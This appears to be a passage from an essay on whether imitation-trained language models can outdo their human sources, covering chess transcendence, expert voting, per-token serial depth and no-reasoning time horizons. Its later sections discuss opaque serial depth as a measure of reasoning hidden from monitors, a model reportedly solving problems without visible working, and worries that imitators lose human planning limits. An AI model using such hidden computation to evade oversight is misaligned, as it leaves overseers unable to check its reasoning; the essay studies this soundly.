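So the model has to beat the best expert and not just the average one. ("Expert" means anyone who produced training data, including people who play chess badly.)

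The first result is negative. A perfect imitator that samples its answers does only as well, on average, as the answers it learned from. If each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, this means that

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the model never transcends experts of this kind.

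But a model doesn't have to sample in proportion to its probabilities, because a setting called temperature can adjust them. At temperature 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are, and at lower temperatures it picks the likelier options more often. At 0.5, for instance, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns a 60/40 split into about 69/31. Close to zero, it nearly always picks the top option. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always giving the top answer would beat the best expert. They describe this as a majority vote among the experts.

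A model can outdo its contributors even when it learns from only one expert. If the expert usually gives the right answer and otherwise picks at random, the right answer is the most probable one, and a model that always chooses the most probable answer makes none of the expert's slips.

### Chess players below a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is around 1500. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

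With the temperature close to zero, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the 1000 model roughly 500 points above every player it had learned from. These two models beat their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with the 1500 cap never beat its cap.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, choosing the top move instead of sampling raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move, and they don't all make it at the same moment. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, imagine a complete beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players and always making the move that most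 of them shout. Most of the players will notice when the queen is under attack, even if some miss it.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its training data lacked diversity. A 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with frequent lapses, but a 1500-rated player lacks knowledge that a 2000-rated player has, and a vote can't supply it. In support, they found that players agreed on moves more often in the datasets with higher rating caps. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than a hundred times, mainly openings and endgames, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

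Another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play above 1500 without seeing the board, but later work makes that less likely. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took the three capped models and a fourth of the same size that had learned from players of all ratings, and trained copies of each on grandmasters' games. The copies of the fourth model ended up well ahead of the others.

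Frisoni and colleagues did not repeat the test of the caps, but two other results support the basic finding. An older program, Maia 1, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the ratings of ten chess models spanned about 670 points when the models sampled their moves, but similar models were only about 30 points apart when they played their most probable move. Much of the apparent difference in skill between such models therefore comes from how often they pick low-probability moves.

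Zhang and colleagues write that the effect removes errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not devise.

### Three authors who are each right 70% of the time

Suppose three authors separately answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that has learned all their answers gives "yes" a probability of two thirds if two of them said yes. If it samples, it's right 70% of the time, like each author. If it always gives the more probable answer, it's right whenever at least two authors were:

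$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If the three authors instead meet first, vote on every question and publish a single set of answers, those answers are right 78.4% of the time. A model that imitates them is equally accurate at any temperature. A model trained on the authors' separate answers needs a sampling rule to beat the individual authors, but this one doesn't because the vote has already combined their answers.

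| Training data | Ordinary sampling | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers from three authors | 70% | 78.4% |
| Joint answers from a team of three | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Joint answers from three such teams | 78.4% | 88.0% |
| Separate answers from the same nine authors | 70% | 90.1% |

The nine authors are slightly more useful apart than in teams if the model takes the vote, because a team's published answer doesn't show whether its members were unanimous or split two to one. But real teams do more than vote. A statistician can explain to the others why they're wrong, which is one source of the gains from review and editing. People who confer can also come to share a mistake, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which simply seeing other people's predictions made a crowd's opinions less diverse and its combined forecast worse.

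The model in the second row of the table achieves transcendence if the definition counts the three people as the experts, because it beats each of them by 8.4 points without any special sampling. It doesn't if the team counts as the expert, because it only equals the team. The impossibility result still holds in either case, since it covers a model that averages its experts, and the team's answers aren't an average of what its members would have written alone.

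Voting works less well on prose than on chess moves. A chess move is written in roughly one way, but the same idea can start with many different words. Suppose 60% of authors would explain something correctly, split evenly among five opening words, so that 12% of all authors use each one. The other 40% would give a wrong explanation, and all would begin it with the same word. A program that always picks the most probable next word will start on the wrong explanation. Zhang and colleagues did find that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but those answers were short, and the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

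A vote also removes good ideas that only a few people have. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, treats the gap between the word an author used and the most likely word as noise, which a model can reduce. One commenter replied that the gap is sometimes noise and sometimes creativity. Frisoni and colleagues similarly say that chess models trained on everyone's games at once suppress rare but effective strategies.

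### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied voting and two other routes to transcendence in an invented world. The world has about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Simulated experts each know some of the facts and hold false beliefs about the rest. They write paragraphs about what they believe, and a language model trains on the paragraphs. The names are new, so the model can't have learned any of the facts beforehand.

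In the first experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made random mistakes about the others. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of them correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

A vote can succeed when four voters in five are wrong if the wrong votes are split among many answers. Around 20 of the 100 experts name Galadron Abyss, while the other 80 name many different places, so the true answer still gets the most votes. This wouldn't work on yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the three authors in the earlier example were each right only 20% of the time, their majority would be right 10.4% of the time.

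Shared misconceptions cause the same problem. Suppose that every author believes the same falsehood on a fifth of the questions, and that each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each author is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of three is right 76.6% of the time instead of 78.4%, and adding more authors could never raise that above 80%.

In a 1906 contest, the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The forum post cites this result to argue that the ceiling for a language model is the wisdom of the crowd, not that of its individual members. A commenter objected that this shows only that better-than-human reasoning is possible, because most human error might be bias instead of noise, and averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Douven (2026) explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that averaging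 helps because forecasters' errors are partly independent. It's an open question how much human error is shared.

AI models can fail this condition badly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models probably had much of their training text in common, so human authors may be more independent.

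### Experts who write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues think that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it, so their second route relies on people writing mostly about subjects they understand, not on a vote. A lawyer is more likely than a chemist to comment on a question of law, so a model that predicts what people write about law is mostly predicting lawyers.

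For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which samples can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$, $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$, and the average is over the test questions. The condition means that the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. To see why, note that the model beats $a$ only if, on balance, $b$ is better than $a$ on the questions that $b$ writes about. It beats $b$ only if, on balance, $a$ is better than $b$ on the questions that $a$ writes about. Adding these two requirements gives the condition.

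Suppose a chemist is right about 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of statistics questions, and a statistician has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 70%. If each writes only about their own subject, a model that samples its answers from the distribution of their writing gets 90%. If one text in five on each subject comes from the other subject's specialist, the model gets 82%. If both people write equally often about both subjects, it gets 70%, and if they mostly write about each other's subject, it can do worse than either of them.

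This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. It is also consistent with the rule that a perfect imitator's texts are on average only as good as the texts it learned from, because the chemist chose the subjects of the published texts, which are therefore better than the chemist's answers to random questions. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the chemist were better at statistics too, adding the statistician's texts could only lower the score.

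In the invented world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of some areas. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts got nearly everything right, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. But the experts' false beliefs seem to have been random and separate, as in the first experiment. If so, this test shows that specialization helps, but not that it can overcome a misconception shared by everyone outside the field.

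The route fails on subjects where the people who write the most know the least. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives conspiracy theories and astrology as examples. When someone asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as an astrologer would. Cunningham also argues that if people wrote down their guesses about everything, a model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the subjects that person knows.

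Joint authorship can satisfy the condition within a single document, because a statistician among the authors usually writes the statistics section or at least checks it. A reviewer who objects to a confident claim outside the authors' field has a similar effect.

Two experiments from 2026 support the idea of drawing on specialists, although neither used ordinary human text. In *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026), a model learned from four AI teachers with different strengths and beat each of them overall. But on one measure it scored 32.87, slightly below the best teacher's 34.31, so it hadn't absorbed everything the teachers could do.

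Frisoni and colleagues combined five of their grandmaster imitators with a component that learned to choose between them during a game. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the combination scored 15 points more than the model they had started from, while the best single imitator gained 11.5. It also beat versions whose parts had learned from random shares of the same games. This suggests that it helps to know which player made which move. Finished documents with several authors usually don't show who wrote what. But the combined program didn't outdo the grandmasters, whose average rating was above 2,800. It scored only about 69% of the available points against an opponent set to play very weakly.

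### Facts that no single expert holds

The third route is to answer questions that none of the experts could. Cunningham has a small mathematical model of this, illustrated here with an invented example. Two farmers both know that a field yields 10 tonnes with fertilizer and irrigation. One also knows that it yields 7 with fertilizer alone, and the other that it yields 8 with irrigation alone. Neither knows what it yields untreated. Someone who reads both farmers' records can work this out if the two effects add up. Irrigation adds 3 tonnes and fertilizer adds 2, so the untreated field yields 5.

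Abreu and colleagues tested a simpler kind of combination. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government there. Working out who governs the place where Glimmerhold died requires both facts. The model trained on both experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which a single expert knew both steps. The test used only questions whose two steps were known by different experts.

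The 1-billion-parameter model got 34% of these right. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have got 20%. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, so its errors usually came from failing to connect two of them. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer, in this case Galadron Abyss, raised the score to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into one of selection, because once the middle step is written down, some expert knows the rest.

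They also offer a reason why a model should learn to combine facts. A learner that favors simple solutions could memorize either every two-step answer or the single facts and a rule for joining them. The second is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the rule's complexity. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the model should have learned the rule unless the rule was very complex. A score of 34% suggests that real networks don't favor simpler solutions so consistently. Preliminary tests suggested that larger models would do only slightly better without the written step, although all the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards.

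The score did rise steadily as Abreu and colleagues added more examples, and jointly written text could make the most difference by supplying them. Their experts never worked together, so the model never saw anyone connect facts from two areas. A paper by a chemist and a statistician makes such connections throughout, and often writes out the intermediate steps. These experiments did not test whether such text would help a model make connections that its authors had not made, but it contains the kind of example the model lacked.

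### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Beating every contributor can still fall far short of what the contributors know between them. Cunningham separates four standards that a model might meet, by comparing its errors with:

- the average person's error (weak)
- the error of everyone's averaged answer (medium)
- the error of the best person (strong)
- the error of whoever is best on each particular question (super-strong).

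Transcendence is the strong standard. In the three-author example, the majority answer meets it, because it is right on 78.4% of the questions and each author is right on only 70%. To meet the super-strong standard, the model would have to be right on 97.3% of the questions, which is the share that at least one author gets right. The Colombian law test has a similar gap. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

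Cunningham argues that a model can't meet the super-strong standard by cancelling noise or drawing on specialists. It might do so by combining different people's knowledge, or through two further mechanisms. In the first, the model may have better prior assumptions than people do and notice a pattern in their observations that they missed, as with Brahe's journal. Cunningham adds that the wording of the prompt then matters. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as a person of the time would, but if the prompt is "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the position the pattern predicts.

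In 2023, Cunningham found no clear example of a language model outdoing every contributor to its training data, and noted that many tests couldn't reveal one because they treat human answers as correct. Reasoning models have since solved open mathematical problems, but they also learn by trial and reward, so their successes don't show what imitation alone can achieve.

The other mechanism uses tacit knowledge, meaning what people can recognize but can't explain or produce on demand. Most readers can recognize a persuasive paragraph, but few can write one. A model that had learned readers' judgements could generate many paragraphs and keep the one they would rate highest. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters valued.

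This goes beyond imitating text, since someone has to collect the ratings or run the search. But editors have always used tacit knowledge in much the same way. An editor who couldn't have drafted a chapter can still see that its third page drags and ask the author to revise it until it no longer does.

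## How much slow work fits into producing the next word

An author and an editor can spend a week on one page, while a language model that writes straight through gets one run of its network, called a forward pass, for each token. Yudkowsky's remark that people spend days crafting text that a model has to predict on the fly is therefore partly about capacity. The network's design limits how many sequential steps a pass can contain, and experiments give a rough idea of how much human thinking those steps can replace.

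### The budget for one token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. The first layer takes in the text, each later layer works on the results of the one before it, and the last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. At every position, a layer can also look up results from earlier positions. The program stores these intermediate results, called activations, so later passes can use them.

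A layer does a huge number of calculations at the same time. But a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be.

A long document takes thousands of passes, but they don't allow a chain of steps thousands of times as long. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that a transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens it writes. Suppose a network has 60 layers, and a calculation needs 100 layers' worth of consecutive steps. The first pass completes 60 of them. The next pass could use the stored result only in a layer above the 60th, which doesn't exist. To do the other 40 steps, the model has to write the result down as a token, which then enters the first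 layer with the rest of the text.

Stored activations help a model plan. If a 60-layer network chooses a punchline in layer 40 while writing the set-up of a rap verse, layers 41 to 60 can use that choice at every later word. But the network can't start another 60 layers of work from that choice.

Tokens carry very little information by comparison. One of the networks that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can convey at most about 17 bits. A model writing finished text can't use all of that, because it has to pick a token that fits the text.

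How far the model can spread its work over many passes depends on which steps are written in the document. When a proof states its lemmas one by one, later passes can build on them. The abstract of the same paper states the conclusion first, so the model has to predict it without those steps, which appear later or not at all.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other, so extra helpers don't make solving it faster, even if both puzzles take the same total amount of work.

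The formal definition uses circuits made of simple gates. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a depth that grows very slowly and a number of gates that grows only polynomially as the input gets longer. Any other problem is inherently serial. A likely example is Rule 110, in which eight simple rules turn each row of black and white cells into the next. No known general method finds the color of a cell in the thousandth row much faster than working through the rows in between.

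Suppose a training document contains only the first row and the thousandth, because whoever made it ran a short program and deleted the rows in between. A model predicting the thousandth row has to do the work of the missing rows within the depth of one forward pass. If the document included every row, each would be easy to predict from the one before.

Researchers have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision and polynomial width can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of constant depth can solve. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies this result to the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. An example is working out from a long list of flights whether a traveller can get from one city to another by changing planes. Under standard assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth can't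 always answer such questions in one pass.

Liu and colleagues have to assume that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently serial, as most complexity theorists believe. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), in 2024 Chen and colleagues were the first to prove limits for multi-layer transformers without such an assumption. Those limits depend on how much information the network can handle at each position.

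The results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays the same, so they can't be used to tell whether 60 layers are enough for a particular thirty-page argument. Liu and colleagues add that a problem may be serial in its worst cases while a parallel method handles most of the cases that come up, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Finally, some problems, such as factoring the large products of primes in Yudkowsky's list, are hard because every known method takes a huge amount of work, whatever order the steps are done in.

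Written-out reasoning gets around the limit on depth because each written step is fed back into the network's first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) develops the theory and tests it on networks with few layers. A few steps aren't enough, however. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, which would mean about ten steps for a thousand-token input. Widening the network is no substitute either, since the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

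The serial limit is harder to see directly in a real model. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites tests of Codex, an early model for writing code, on problems that chained together simple operations on text. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so five more would cut it by a factor of 32 to 243. A shortage of serial steps would produce this kind of decline, but so would a 40% chance of handling each operation correctly, with no shortage of steps.

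### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this limit by a system's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation it can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret, such as a written token.

Counting layers would be too crude, because one layer can do more than another. So they imagine the network as a circuit whose gates each do one simple operation on at most two numbers. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of only 10, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. For a network that computes a function $f$, the depth is

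$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths from input to output. The restriction on size rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but absurdly large. Nobody can find the best circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

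For the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At 1,024 tokens the bound is 11,522, and at 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, it's 11,662. A document 128 times as long therefore adds about 1% to the longest chain of unwritten steps. (These steps are single additions, multiplications and the like, so 11,662 of them are nothing like 11,662 thoughts.)

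*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies a version of the measure to whole systems. If a model reasons in ordinary text, its entire run has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass, even if it saves written notes for later or exchanges text with other models. A hundred models that write to each other can do far more than one, but every chain of steps longer than a single pass goes through text.

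Other designs allow much more serial computation. Some experimental models feed the network's last activations back in at the bottom instead of choosing a token, so the depths of successive passes add up. Text diffusion models produce a whole block of text at once and then revise it over several rounds, which is more like how an author works on a draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares such a model with an ordinary one from the same family. By an automatic count, which gives looser bounds, the ordinary model has a depth of 21,235. DiffusionGemma has a depth of 608,016 if people can't interpret the information it passes between rounds, but only 23,571 if they can. The larger figure assumes 48 rounds of revision, but in practice the model uses 12 to 16.

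Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has hardly grown in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth is therefore unlikely to explain any large recent improvement in what open models can do without writing, though the depth of the leading closed models isn't public. Developers have added serial work by having models write more.

### Minutes of human work in an unwritten step

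A depth of 11,662 doesn't show how much of an author's work a pass can replace. Researchers have estimated this by making models answer questions immediately and looking at how long people need for the questions the models get right. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the maths problems that take people about 3.5 minutes.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, with prompts and answer formats that stopped the models from reasoning in writing first. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

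$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's success rate on questions that take a person $t$ minutes, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls off. The model's time horizon is $h$, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to reach the right answer. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, meaning it could skip roughly a thousand words of written reasoning.

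The human times are less reliable than they look. Ward and colleagues had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The trend was similar when they used only the questions with measured times. Memorisation is another problem, because some questions test factual recall, and a model that has memorised a fact hasn't compressed three minutes of human thinking. Ward and colleagues believe that the horizon mostly reflects reasoning, since many of the questions require it, but they accept that it does so imperfectly.

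In the other direction, a reasoning model may do worse than it could when it has to answer at once, because that situation is unfamiliar. Some benchmarks also required longer answers or several rounds of action, which let a model build on what it had already written, so the horizon isn't strictly a measure of one pass.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates.

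At one doubling every 373 days, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. Ward and colleagues had projected a horizon of about 25 minutes for 2030, but their projection covered a mixture of subjects and not just mathematics, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Astra may be better at using a similar number of layers, or it may have more of them. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper design, but OpenAI hasn't published the details that would show whether Astra has more layers.

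### Forty minutes and five hundred hours

Even 40 minutes is very short compared with the time spent on most edited text. Suppose a team spends 500 hours on a paper of 8,000 words (the figures are invented). That is 750 times as long as 40 minutes, which suggests that fluent generation can't come close to reproducing the team's work.

But the same 500 hours come to only 3.75 minutes per word, and the model makes a new pass for every word. Measured per word, GPT-5.5 was already nearly fast enough, and Astra is more than fast enough.

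The second way of counting is inaccurate for a paper because the work doesn't divide into 8,000 equal pieces and a pass can't always carry on from the last one. The authors may spend 300 of their hours deciding what the title should claim, while a model that starts with the title has a dozen passes to decide this. A later pass also can't extend a chain of reasoning that used all the layers of an earlier one, unless the result has been written down. The per-word figure is more accurate for the discussion section, because so much of the paper is already written by then.

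The first way of counting is too pessimistic because it treats all hours of work as steps that must follow one another. If five authors each work 100 hours at the same time, no chain of dependent steps is 500 hours long. A copy-editor can check the spelling on page 3 without waiting for the statistician to finish page 12, and a wide network can do both in the same pass.

So joint authorship is easier to fit into a forward pass than slow revision by one person. The hardest thing to fit is a long series of decisions in which each depends on how the last one turned out. For example, a failed proof may lead an author to weaken the theorem, and the weaker theorem then needs a different proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that, under widely held conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

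Reliability makes the comparison less favourable to models. A 50% success rate is useful for comparing models, but a paper may contain twenty places that each need a few minutes' hard thought. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each one right, and its errors were independent, it would get all twenty right in about one paper in a million.

### A searching chess program, compressed

Time horizons compare a model's quick answers with people's slow work, but they don't show a network learning from that work. Chess is a cleaner test because one program can do the slow work and a network can learn to reproduce the results.

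In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to predict how Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, rates moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of more than 24 years of computing. To play, the transformer rates every legal move and picks the best, without searching through continuations.

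In a tournament between programs, the network reached a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. By the usual formula, a 412-point gap means the network would score about 9% against that version. Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves, with and without search. Each has a network that proposes moves and another that rates positions.

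| Program | Move network alone | Position network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added between 440 and 693 points, even though these networks had learned from games in which the program used search. A network can therefore learn a great deal from slow work and still perform well below the process that produced it.

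A network can also fall short of its teacher and still beat people easily. In fast games on Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299, though the two pools of players are hard to compare. This supports the no-limit claim in one respect, since a single quick judgement can be better than what a person produces with more time to think. But the teacher was a chess program far stronger than any person, so the result is weak evidence of how much a network can gain from human work.

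Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, either on the estimates for all legal moves or only on the move Stockfish preferred, which was the version closest to next-token prediction. The networks trained on the estimates solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, while those trained on the preferred move solved 65.7%. Much of the difference came from the amount of data, because a position has many legal moves but only one preferred move. Finished text has the same drawback, because it contains only the sentences its authors kept.

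Adding layers didn't close the gap with Stockfish. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. This counts against the idea that serial depth was the main obstacle in these small networks. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would catch up.

The network also had a weakness in positions it was winning easily. It rated many moves as equally good, and its input was only the current board, with no record of its earlier plan. So it could start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose between the moves in such positions. A language model is less exposed to this problem because it can read its earlier words and use its stored activations, but it has to work out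 again any plan that appears in neither.

Chess is well suited to compression because every position obeys the same rules, and the network could use billions of examples to learn patterns that replace search. Some of an author's slow work can be compressed in the same way. Millions of writers have struggled to put a paragraph in a sensible order, and a model that has seen the results can do it at once. But an author who spends a month finding the flaw in a particular proof leaves only one example, and the next proof has a different flaw.

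### Systems that write before they answer

The limit on one pass applies to fluent generation, where a model writes the finished text from beginning to end. Most deployed systems can also write pages of reasoning that the reader never sees, run programs, and revise a draft. With a thousand tokens of written reasoning, a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 can take up to 11.7 million serial steps instead of 11,662, although only information that fits into the tokens can return to the model's first layer.

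According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the research organisation METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. That is about 80 times the 3.5 minutes that Greenblatt measured for the model without written reasoning, though the ratio is only a rough guide because METR tests other kinds of tasks. At a success rate of 80%, METR's estimate dropped to 27 minutes.

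The two abilities have also grown at different speeds. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days for work without written reasoning with one of 182 days for software tasks on which models can reason in writing. The trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without notes, reports that the model with the whole system available scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems.

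A system like this can work through the argument before writing the abstract, as human authors do. It can try to prove a theorem, fail, weaken the theorem and start again, keeping a record of each attempt so that later passes can use it. Its network may have run a hundred thousand times before it writes the first word of the finished paper.

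## Which demonstrator a safety argument should name

A system that writes pages of private reasoning before starting a paper doesn't work like the person who typed the paper. Anyone who argues that such a system is safe because it imitates humans still has to say which humans. They also need evidence that those humans don't do the harmful thing in question and that the model behaves as they do.

A short inequality connects the two. Let $B$ be a harmful event, and let $P_D(B)$ and $P_M(B)$ be its probabilities when the demonstrator or the model acts in the same situations. Suppose that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$ between them. Then

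$$P_M(B) \le P_D(B) + \delta.$$

In the example of the prize and the frog, the expert never opens the frog's box, so naming the expert as demonstrator makes the first term 0. But a predictor that never got the tip opens that box half the time, which makes $\delta$ at least one half. If the named demonstrator also chooses without the tip, $\delta$ drops to 0 and the first term rises to one half. The bound is one half in both cases. Naming a different demonstrator doesn't make the model safer, because it only changes how much of the bound comes from the demonstrator's record and how much from imperfect imitation. A demonstrator is useful to name if somebody can estimate both terms.

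### Five candidates

A published paper has at least five possible demonstrators. The last in the table is the imaginary scribe, who writes the finished text from first word to last and knows only the words written so far.

| Demonstrator | Acts in situations someone could record? | Skill of a perfect imitator | Evidence about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | Yes | One person's first attempt | Human history |
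| Named author, with all the time taken | Mostly, apart from private thought | One person's best work | Human history |
| Team | Partly | Several specialists' combined work | The history of groups, which is less reassuring |
| Institution, with reviewers and selection | Partly | Reviewed and selected work by many teams | The record of slow organisations under outside checks |
| Scribe | No, because it doesn't exist | Whatever the text contains | None |

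The person typing is nearly the right demonstrator to name for a forum comment written in a minute. But the typist's skill doesn't limit the quality of an edited paper, so it doesn't limit a model that imitates the paper either. In the earlier example with an editor, 82% of the published arguments were free of errors, compared with 36% of the first drafts.

Allowing the author months of work weakens the argument about conduct only slightly. Cohen and Hutter's premise is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that includes people who schemed for decades, with advisers and time to revise their plans. So the slow author's record of not gaining such control is as good as the typist's, even though the slow author is much more skilled.

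Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* notes that a human's decision may depend on context, and that the solution may look very different without it. Krueger's main worry is that the learner will recover human planning but lose its limits. For example, a person might plan only a certain number of steps ahead, and the learner might infer the same kind of planning without that limit. Text that took months to write seems likely to make this mistake easier, because it results from longer plans.

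Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar worry, about explanations that are close to the right one. They reply that training scores an explanation on its own fit to the data, so an advanced learner that is one small change away from a better explanation will probably make the change. That helps only if the text shows where its authors stopped planning. Some of it does, since papers admit limitations and leave problems for later, but much of it doesn't, because people don't write down the plans they decided weren't worth the trouble.

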